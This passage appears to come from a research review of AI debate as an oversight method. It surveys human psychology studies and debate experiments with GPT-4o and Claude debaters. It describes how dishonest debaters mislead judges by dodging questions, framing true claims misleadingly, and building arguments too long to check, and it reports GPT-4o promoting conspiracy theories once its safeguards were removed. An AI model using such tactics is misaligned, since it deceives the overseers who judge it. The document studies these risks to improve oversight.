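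The researchers measured extremity as how far a person's position was from the midpoint of another 7-point scale. Among people who stated their position both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound more moderate after a poor explanation, so a second group stated their position only after explaining, and their extremity averaged 1.19. In another experiment, some people listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy works, and their positions did not become more moderate.

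Later studies have replicated the drop in reported understanding but not the moderation of people's positions. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replications by Crawford and Ruscio, with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again reported less understanding after explaining how a policy works, but their positions were no less extreme. The replications also confirmed the older finding that people believe something more strongly after justifying it. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists another failed replication from 2023, in which Walker and colleagues found that people's positions were more extreme after they described their understanding of a policy.

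A judge who has to explain a mechanism may therefore become less sure that they understand it but still give the same verdict. Verdicts on factual questions might change more easily than political positions, which also depend on values, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Easy science texts

Most debate judges will read explanations more often than they write them, and an easy explanation can make readers feel more competent than they are. Scharrer and colleagues call this the *easiness effect*. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes their 2012 experiment, in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims. One version used many technical terms, and the other translated them into familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to consult an expert.

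The same happened with real articles in 2017. According to The Psychologist, readers agreed more with claims in mainstream press articles than with claims in digests written for experts. They were also less likely to say they needed an expert's help after reading the press articles. The researchers think jargon reminds readers how complex a subject is. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their suggestion that simplified accounts give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

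This is partly sensible, because someone who can't follow an argument has little reason to be persuaded by it, and easy texts do help people understand. The science news service idw reports that when a University of Cologne team simplified video summaries of studies, viewers understood them better. The viewers also found the videos more credible and felt better able to evaluate the research themselves, though understanding a summary doesn't give anyone the background to notice what it leaves out.

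The effect doesn't always appear. In one preregistered experiment, 1,467 lay readers did not find easier research summaries more trustworthy. Scharrer and colleagues found a weaker effect when readers knew that a claim was controversial or had read a warning that the topic was complex. Debate judges always know that the claim is controversial, because the other debater is disputing it.

A judge's existing beliefs may matter too. In the 2021 study, 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change read easy and difficult texts for and against that view. Easy wording seemed to help only the texts they already agreed with. In an earlier study by Goldberg and Carmichael, simple language made people like their own side's policies more and reject opposing policies more strongly, though it may also have made it clearer which side each policy was on. If either pattern holds in debates,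 plain writing won't much help an honest debater whose answer the judge finds implausible, but it may help an opponent whose answer the judge expects.

### Repetition makes people surer

Repetition also raises confidence. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed 29,490 judgments by 247 students, who called trivia statements true or false and then rated their certainty from 1 to 6. Ten minutes after the first reading, people were 0.62 to 0.75 points more certain about repeated statements than about new ones. After a week, the difference was 0.15 to 0.30 points. These effects did not differ systematically between true and false statements.

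At ten minutes, repeating a statement raised people's certainty by 0.23 to 0.41 points even when they judged it to be false. So a debater who keeps repeating a claim the judge rejects may make the judge more certain that it is false. This could hurt either debater, but it would hurt an honest one most when the truth is counterintuitive, because the judge is then more likely to have rejected it from the start.

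Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, found a larger increase in certainty from repetition, using statements that looked like Instagram posts. Their 165 participants averaged about 2.97 on the certainty scale for new statements and 4.30 for repeated ones. Their estimates imply that a typical participant called 54% of new statements and 89% of repeated ones true. Half of the statements were true, and participants showed no detectable ability to tell which, so they were right about half the time whether statements were new or repeated.

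### AI explanations

Experiments with AI-written explanations show a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the explanations that language models gave for their answers. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation expressed more certainty, which is reasonable if answers with more certain explanations are more likely to be right. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A word limit for both debaters should remove most of the advantage of a longer explanation.

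In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 questions in each phase, a gain of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. Because the explanations came second, some of the added confidence may have come from practice, but practice evidently didn't make people much more accurate.

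These people saw explanations from one side only. An older study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), included a condition closer to debate, in which people checked a claim with the help of AI explanations both for and against it. They were less confident than people who read retrieved passages instead, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Hearing both sides may therefore make judges more cautious without helping them recognize which of their verdicts to doubt. Across the conditions with some form of help, people were still too confident in their wrong answers, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

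### What overconfidence costs a judge

Clear explanations from both debaters could make a judge more confident without changing who wins. The verdict would be just as accurate, but the judge's stated confidence would be misleading. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time and say they are 60% sure. After reading some very clear explanations, they are right 62% of the time but say they are 85% sure. One common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if wrong. Lower scores are better.

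Before: 0.60 × 0.40² + 0.40 × 0.60² = 0.24

After: 0.62 × 0.15² + 0.38 × 0.85² = 0.29

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges have become slightly more accurate, but taking their probabilities at face value is now worse than assuming 50% every time. This matters if developers keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about.

Overconfidence can also affect the verdict itself, if the judge can ask questions or decide when the debate ends. Stump, Voss and Rummel cite evidence that people look for less information when they feel more certain. A judge who finds the dishonest debater's opening perfectly clear may stop before the honest debater has exposed the mistake. (Experiments on debate have measured how well judges' confidence matches their accuracy.)

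### Asking the judge to explain

Developers could ask judges to explain the disputed mechanism before giving a verdict. Judges should describe, step by step, how the melting cube changes the water level rather than say why they favour one answer, since giving reasons for a belief tends to strengthen it.

Explaining would probably make judges less confident, but a drop in confidence is hard to interpret. If explaining a zipper makes people doubt their knowledge of snow, a judge may become less sure after explaining the ice cube even if they had understood it well. The judge's written explanation is therefore better evidence of their understanding than how they rate themselves afterwards.

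But a fluent explanation can be wrong. A judge who accepts the false argument can write that the air escapes, the ice sinks and the water rises, and may not notice any gap. The true argument requires an explanation of displacement, so a judge who accepts it may get stuck. The test could then make people doubt the right answer more than the wrong one.

Rozenblit and Keil's extra question suggests a way around this, which is to ask about a new case that requires the same principle. For example, suppose the floating ice cube contains a pebble instead of a bubble. While the cube floats, it pushes aside water that weighs as much as the ice and pebble together. Once the ice has melted, the pebble lies on the bottom and pushes aside only its own volume of water, which weighs less than the pebble, so the level falls. A judge who has merely memorised "the level stays the same" will get this wrong,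 and so will one who thinks the level rises whenever something in the glass sinks.

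## When someone argues for the counterintuitive answer

In most of the experiments so far, nobody tried to argue people out of a wrong answer, as an honest debater would. Good reasons can persuade people to accept even very counterintuitive answers, but people's existing beliefs affect how good a reason seems to them.

### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The classic evidence on it comes from *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Evans and his colleagues gave British students two premises, usually in a short news-like passage, and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one case, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive.

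It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the inexpensive ones can't be. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. So the valid conclusion sounds false and the invalid one sounds true. The table shows how often students said that each kind of conclusion followed.

| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
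|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Second | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Third | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| All three | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

On average, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 47 percentage points, and valid logic raised it by 32. The students probably understood the task, since the bias was still there in the third experiment, where the instructions said twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically.

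When the truth is counterintuitive, the judge has to choose between the honest debater's valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion and the dishonest debater's flawed argument for a believable one. The students accepted 71% of the flawed arguments of this kind and 56% of the valid ones. But nobody showed them where the flaws were, which the honest debater is supposed to do in a debate.

The students were also much better at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, similarly found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them to be weaker. A sound argument can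 survive this extra checking, so the greater danger for an honest debater may be that the judge doesn't check the other side's argument at all.

Other explanations are possible. For example, people rated the believable conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have influenced people more in one direction than the other.

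### Everyday arguments

Most arguments aren't syllogisms, and logic alone can't determine how good they are. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) studied how people judge short arguments about American political issues such as abortion. People rated how true they thought eight claims were and how good one argument about each claim was. The good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while the bad ones had flaws such as restating the claim or appealing to its popularity.

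In *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025), people rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but agreeing with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. That ratio depends on the materials, because it compares the largest effect of belief with the gap between two particular sets of arguments. It would presumably have been smaller if the bad arguments had been worse.

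The third experiment included arguments that contradicted themselves. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order and reached different conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning people still rated the version that matched their politics higher.

FORRT lists one successful replication, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory. But that paper also cites older work by Stanovich and West in which people's beliefs predicted their ratings of an argument more strongly than the argument's quality did. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found that 840 British adults rated identical arguments about immigration differently depending on their attitudes to immigrants.

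Some of this is reasonable. If a short argument seems to prove that the Earth is flat, a reader is right to suspect a mistake before finding it. That defence doesn't work for the syllogisms, where people were told to assume the premises were true, and it's hard to apply to two versions of the same self-contradictory text.

These studies may overstate the problem for debate judges. Most people care less about melting ice than about abortion, and each person saw only one side's argument on each topic. Rating an argument is also different from changing one's answer because of it.

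### What one good argument can do

Arguments for a counterintuitive answer are much more persuasive when people can check the answer. One example is the card puzzle from the Nairobi experiment, known as the Wason selection task. If the rule is that every card with an even number is green on the other side, and the cards show 4, 7, green and red, the right cards to turn over are the 4 and the red card. An even number behind the red card would break the rule. Many people choose the green card, though nothing behind it could break the rule.

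Discussion helps a great deal with this puzzle, though the huge bonus didn't. Moshman and Geil found in 1998 that 70% to 80% of people solved it in small groups, compared with the usual 10% to 20% who solve it alone.

Perhaps the people with the right answer just sounded more confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested this by giving people written arguments with no signs of confidence in them. One experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test. The others used this puzzle:

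Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

The answer is yes, though most people say it's impossible to tell because they don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't married, Paul, who is, is looking at her.

After answering, people read arguments that earlier participants had written. The table counts people, except in the first row, which counts answers because each student solved three puzzles.

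| Puzzle and arguments | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection test, one opposing argument | 18 of 40 | 0 of 35 |
| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument | 65 of 166 | 0 of 19 |
| Marriage puzzle, one opposing argument picked at random | 41 of 83 | 0 of 20 |
| Marriage puzzle, one argument for each answer | 21 of 50 | 0 of 5 |

People changed between 39% and 49% of wrong answers to the right one, and they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the experiment with 166 people who started out wrong, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of those could justify their new answer. The more confident half were no harder to persuade than the less confident half (42% changed their answer, compared with 36%).

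The argument's logic, rather than its wording, seems to have persuaded people. Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person, so that "impossible to tell" became correct. When they showed people the same arguments as before, only one of the 26 people who had the right answer abandoned it.

### Reasons compared with authority and numbers

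*Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used the same puzzle to compare arguments with other reasons for changing an answer. The table shows how many people switched from the usual wrong answer to the right one.

| What people learned | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the right answer | 0% |
| The experimenters said which answer was right | 39% |
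| The experimenters said which answer was right and gave a complete argument | 78% |
| An earlier participant gave an incomplete argument | 22% |
| An earlier participant gave a complete argument | 50% |

Most people rejected the right answer when the experimenters only announced it, much as many people had stuck to 10 cents for the ball. When the experimenters also gave the reason, twice as many people accepted the answer, and they were more likely to understand it. Of the people who switched to the right answer, 63% of those who had read an argument for it could give a complete one themselves, compared with 32% of those who had only been told the answer.

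A debater who appeals to their own expertise would probably do worse than the experimenters did. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier et al., 2019) found that most people adopted an expert's answer in a perceptual task after seeing first-hand evidence that they should. People who only read a description of the expert's competence deferred much less.

The judge had to work out the missing steps in the incomplete arguments. One consisted only of the claim that the answer would be true whatever Linda's marital status, which is correct but doesn't explain why. An honest debater with a counterintuitive answer therefore shouldn't shorten the argument too much, even though a short one is easier to read.

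People who have accepted a counterintuitive answer can also persuade others. Claidière and colleagues had 226 students work on the marriage puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem, in groups that averaged 19 people. In half the groups, students could talk to their neighbours, and in the others they could only show each other their answers. Right answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even in one where only 2 of 14 students had the right answer at first. Seeing other people's answers without discussing them didn't speed up improvement. One of the groups that talked started with nobody who had the right answer, and never found it.

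In another experiment, each person read an argument for the right answer and then wrote their own. The researchers passed only the complete, correct arguments on to new participants, and after eight rounds the arguments were still as convincing as at the start. The experiment doesn't show that arguments stay convincing without this selection. But people who accepted an answer often wrote a fuller explanation than the one they had read, so many of them must have understood it.

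### When the truth wins in a group

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished *intellective* tasks, where people can demonstrate that an answer is correct, from *judgmental* tasks, such as matters of taste or rough estimates. On intellective tasks, one member with the right answer is often enough to convince a group, which psychologists call "truth wins". On judgmental tasks, the majority usually prevails. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable.

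1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information.
3. Members who haven't found the answer know enough to recognise it when someone shows it to them.
4. The member who has found it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The marriage puzzle meets all four conditions. Swiss students solved it alone and then in small groups, and the share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Trouche and colleagues analysed 11 groups in which somebody had the right answer, and all 11 adopted it.

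A well-trained honest debater should meet the fourth condition easily. The third is difficult to meet when the judge knows little about the subject. Debaters can sometimes get around this by narrowing the dispute to one step that the judge can check, as in the example about prime numbers. But if the question is why a bank failed, there may be no such step.

Discussion can do harm when the third condition fails. Trouche and colleagues describe a study by Levin and Druyan in which children did worse after discussing a physics problem. To solve it, the children had to distinguish the speed of a point on a rotating object from the speed of the rotation itself, which they probably hadn't learned to do. Their wrong answers may have been more sensible, given what they knew. Stanovich and West found that arguments for the standard answer to base-rate problems, such as the one about cancer screening,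 were no more convincing than arguments against it.

A confident person can also persuade others to accept a wrong answer to a simple problem. In a study of pairs solving easy maths problems, the more confident person was wrong in 12 pairs, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Other research found that people who alone have the right answer sometimes don't speak up if they feel unsure. Debate at least prevents this silence, because the rules require the honest debater to speak.

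### Explaining why the tempting answer is wrong

Demonstrating the right answer may not be enough to convince people. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds a puzzle about a collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20. Many people say €10, because buying the stamp back for €10 more than it sold for feels like a loss that cancels the first gain.

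On the stamp puzzle, only 8 of the 13 groups in which a child had found the right answer adopted it, compared with 14 of 15 such groups on the other two puzzles. The children who were right about the stamp could do the sum, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't explain why €10 was wrong.

A small change to the story can help. When an earlier study replaced the single object with two different ones, the share of undergraduates who gave the tempting answer fell from 46% to 12%. With two stamps, it's obvious that each sale makes a €10 profit. An honest debater could likewise look for a parallel case in which the judge's intuition gives the right answer. For the ice cube, the debater might ask the judge to imagine sealing the bubble inside a thin, weightless shell. As the ice melts, the shell rises out of the water, and the judge can see that letting the air out of it wouldn't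 raise the water level.

Disagreement may also help the judge. Mercier argued in 2016 that people evaluate arguments better than they produce them, so reasoning should work better when opinions conflict. But according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, groups do best when their members disagree and also have a common interest. AI debate lacks the common interest, because the dishonest debater wins only if the judge is wrong.

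### Conversations with AI systems

Puzzles are easier to settle than beliefs people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months.

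Follow-up experiments in 2025 suggest that the conversations worked because of the evidence. The conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, but stopped working when the researchers told the AI system to persuade people without facts. This fits the experiments on puzzles, in which people changed their minds when they had a reason to.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), by the same team, tested whether AI systems could also argue for conspiracy theories. People discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories, and a later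 conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the effect.

These results are worrying for a judge who hears only one side, but less worrying for debate. A dishonest debater who has to stick to checkable facts is much less persuasive, and the honest debater can provide the correction. In the experiment, however, the AI system that had promoted the theory had no chance to respond to the correction.

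AI systems are also becoming more persuasive than the people who argued for wrong answers in these studies. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Neither result shows that AI is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones.

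### A better case for the wrong answer

Few of these experiments gave the false answer as skilled an advocate as the true answer. In the marriage puzzle, the people who argued for "impossible to tell" had made that mistake themselves. They mostly said that Linda's marital status isn't given, which readers who chose the same answer had already thought of. They hadn't trained to defend the answer and had no chance to reply to the argument against it.

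The right answer didn't clearly win, even against this weak opposition. Of the 55 people who read an argument for each side, 5 (9%) were right beforehand and 26 (47%) were right afterwards. That is a large improvement, but if these had been debate verdicts, the wrong side would have won 29 to 26. With so few people, the true share could easily be above or below 50%.

Claidière and colleagues also showed people one argument for each answer, along with how many others had supposedly chosen it. Among those who started with the usual wrong answer, 47% switched when most others were said to be wrong and 62% when most were said to be right. About 77% of people started with that answer, so if everyone else was right throughout, final accuracy would be

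0.23 + 0.77 × 0.47 = 59% and 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.62 = 71%

This would be enough for debate to reward honesty, but a more skilful opponent could lower the figures. One group of Swiss students defended the wrong answer more cleverly. A member had solved the marriage puzzle alone, but the group settled on "impossible to tell" because widowed people or those in civil unions might not count clearly as married or unmarried. Trouche and colleagues thought this was defensible and left the group out of their analysis. A debater assigned the wrong answer would have a strong incentive to look for a similar argument.

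## AI debates whose judges start with the wrong belief

The Swiss students found their loophole about widows by accident, while trying to answer correctly. A debater who has to win by defending a false answer will search for loopholes, and the judge may already believe that answer. Researchers have tested debate under these conditions with physics puzzles, claims about COVID-19 and little-known facts about technology.

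### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the 2019 project that used the melting ice cube, Barnes and colleagues had people play the part of AI debaters. One person honestly defended the right answer to a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, and another defended a clearly worse answer. The researchers wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and that no simple argument could settle, so they left out puzzles like the one about Linda's marriage.

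At first the debaters took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and online workers read the transcripts and picked a winner. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which a method that beats a baseline by only a few points might not provide. The high target also let them spot failures after a handful of debates, without collecting hundreds of verdicts.

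Barnes and colleagues give no tally of those verdicts, so it isn't clear how far the debates fell short of 90%. They do report that honest debaters got into trouble when dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. Judges then lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

Dishonest debaters also often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. An old riddle works the same way. Three guests pay $30 for a hotel room. The clerk realises the room costs $25 and gives the porter $5 to return to them. The porter keeps $2 and gives each guest $1. The guests have now paid $27 and the porter has $2, which makes $29, so where is the other dollar?

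Every figure in the riddle is correct, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal the mistake, which is to add the porter's $2 to the $27 that already includes it. The easiest way to clear this up is to start again and say where the $30 went: $25 to the hotel, $2 to the porter and $3 back to the guests. Barnes and colleagues similarly found that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked the dishonest argument than when they made a case of their own. The researchers changed the rules so that both sides present their cases at the same time and then object to each other's.

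Another rule change, meant to stop debaters from dodging, created a new version of the problem. The team had each debate narrow down to one disputed claim, which decided the winner. But if all the dishonest debater's claims are true, the honest debater has no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes their 2020 solution, which let debaters also dispute whether the claims together support the answer.

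By then they were also screening judges, accepting only people who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question. This gave them careful judges who still found the physics hard.

They had no solution for arguments so long that neither debater could find the mistake. Suppose both debaters know that a huge number is the product of two primes, but neither knows which two. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. The dishonest debater can then keep splitting the ranges in half. Once there are 32 ranges, at most two of them contain a factor, so a judge who checks the claim about one range at random has at most a 1 in 16 chance of finding a false one.

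Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would be a real problem, because the honest debater might be able to explain why finding factors is so much harder than showing that they exist. But as far as they could tell, they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and nothing obvious distinguished these from honest arguments.

Honest arguments also grew long. Some reached about 30 parts before the researchers had written out half the argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win on it. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent parts should be only about 74% sure that they all hold.

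Of the three projects, this one comes closest to testing whether a complex truth can win a debate. But its questions were complicated and counterintuitive, and the researchers didn't compare them with simpler or more intuitive ones. Complexity, counterintuitiveness and the skill of the human debaters could each have caused the failures.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

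The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as "homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks". They first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. In the debates, one copy of the language model GPT-4o then argued for "true" and another for "false" over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The AI systems could cite sources, but the judges couldn't consult those sources. The table shows how often judges were right in 448 sessions of each kind.

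| Method and judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Debate, all | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Consultancy, all | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

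The sceptics had wrong general beliefs about vaccines, but their first answers on the claims they had to judge were right almost as often as those of the mainstream judges. A general opinion about vaccines is apparently a poor predictor of whether someone will be right about a specific claim, such as one about antibody levels in men and women.

Judges' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more. Judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer in 62% of debates when they were no more than 40% sure, 50% when they were moderately sure, and 33% when they were more than 70% sure. But on the marriage puzzle, confident people were no harder to persuade, perhaps because the argument for the right answer leaves so little to dispute.

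In the consultancy sessions, GPT-4o argued without an opponent. When it argued against a judge's initial answer, 75% of judges with a wrong answer gave it up, as did 51% of those with a right answer. GPT-4o was therefore more persuasive when it was right.

Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Their squared-error score, where lower is better, improved from 0.27 before a debate to 0.23 after it. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so their ratings went from slightly worse than that to slightly better. In consultancy, their score worsened from 0.27 to 0.34.

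The comparison with consultancy probably overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well, so the debate judges had also had practice. The honest debater may have had better sources too, because reliable ones were plentiful, while the researchers often had to search unreliable websites for sources that supported the false answer. Accuracy might have been below 70% if the judges had been less careful or the dishonest debater had had better sources.

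### Little-known facts about technology

Carro and colleagues instead chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the world's first public exascale computer in 2022. The false one is that it became the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower. The two statements in a pair were similar in length and detail, so neither side had a much simpler claim to defend.

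Before reading anything, each judge answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built an exascale computer, and then chose between the two specific statements. About half the judges got the general question wrong. Each judge then read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy wrote three turns of up to 100 words. The full study had 507 participants, some of whom had a consultancy session instead or discussed the debate with others afterwards.

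| Method and judges | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer after the debate. Only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If judges had changed their answers at random, the two groups should have switched at about the same rate, so the debates seem to have helped.

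But 57.6% isn't far above the 50% that judges would get by guessing. With 92 people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. The 16-point gain also looks large partly because this group started so low. The consultancy group, which answered the same kinds of questions, started at 51.3%.

Judges with the wrong general belief improved the most, from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, although this increase isn't statistically significant on its own after correcting for the number of tests. Even after the debate, 25 of these 45 judges chose the false answer, which means training on their verdicts would have rewarded lying. Judges with the right general belief chose the truth 70.2% of the time, so the honest debater did much worse when the truth conflicted with the judge's belief. This fits the prediction about counterintuitive truths, but judges with the wrong belief may also have known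 less about technology in general, which could explain part of the gap.

One debate suggests why these judges were hard to persuade. The question was whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The honest debater said the supersonic airliner Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The dishonest debater replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't settle the dispute by reasoning and has to decide which debater to believe.

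The rules may have made the dishonest debater's job unnecessarily hard by requiring every argument to fit the false general belief, in this case that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A liar who could admit that Concorde flew and dispute only the American policy might have been more convincing. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models persuade judges better when their assigned side matches their prior beliefs. Some of the honest debater's advantage may therefore come from the model arguing less persuasively against its own beliefs, and training could remove that part of the advantage.

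To test whether the benefit carried over to other claims, the researchers asked another group about one claim before the debate and a different claim on the same topic afterward. This group's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That 58.4% was close to the main group's accuracy, but it wasn't reliably better than chance, and the rise could partly reflect an easier second question. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people learned something general about the topic.

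Consultancy made judges much more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while in the debates it rose from 58 to 68.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 made more mistakes after a debate when the researchers had instructed it to start with a false belief. Rahman and colleagues had better results with GPT-4o, which was 78.5% accurate when it imitated particular people from their study, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

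### Confident verdicts and votes

Developers might get better verdicts by keeping only the confident ones. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who only read a debate and people who also discussed it, and 61.3% were right. Of the verdicts given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence, 74.0% were right. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to just 75.0% and left only about a quarter of the verdicts.

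Confidence therefore helps identify the better verdicts, even though the most confident judges were still overconfident. But if judges are most confident when the truth agrees with what they already thought, developers who discard unsure verdicts will mostly discard verdicts on counterintuitive questions. The accuracy of the verdicts they keep would rise without debate getting any better at correcting mistaken beliefs.

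Combining several judges also seemed to help. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighting made little difference to the final result, since 47 groups were right instead of 45.

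Most of the successful groups started with a majority who held the right general belief. In such groups, the weighted vote was right 86.1% of the time after the debate, compared with 44.4% in groups where most members held the wrong belief. A vote can't easily correct a mistake that most of the voters share. The researchers formed these groups after collecting the data and describe their results on groups as preliminary.

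Discussing the question with other judges after reading the debate didn't make judges more accurate. They talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion had helped on the marriage puzzle because somebody could demonstrate the answer, but nobody here could demonstrate that Frontier was an exascale computer, and participants weren't allowed to look it up.

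### How many judges can start out wrong

A debate should correct wrong answers and leave right ones alone, and the published percentages from both experiments let us assess the two separately.

| Experiment | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
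| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. It did better overall because fewer judges abandoned right answers. This makes sense, because a consultant who is wrong meets no opposition, whereas in a debate someone always defends the truth. But the other debater gives judges who already believe the falsehood a reason not to change their minds.

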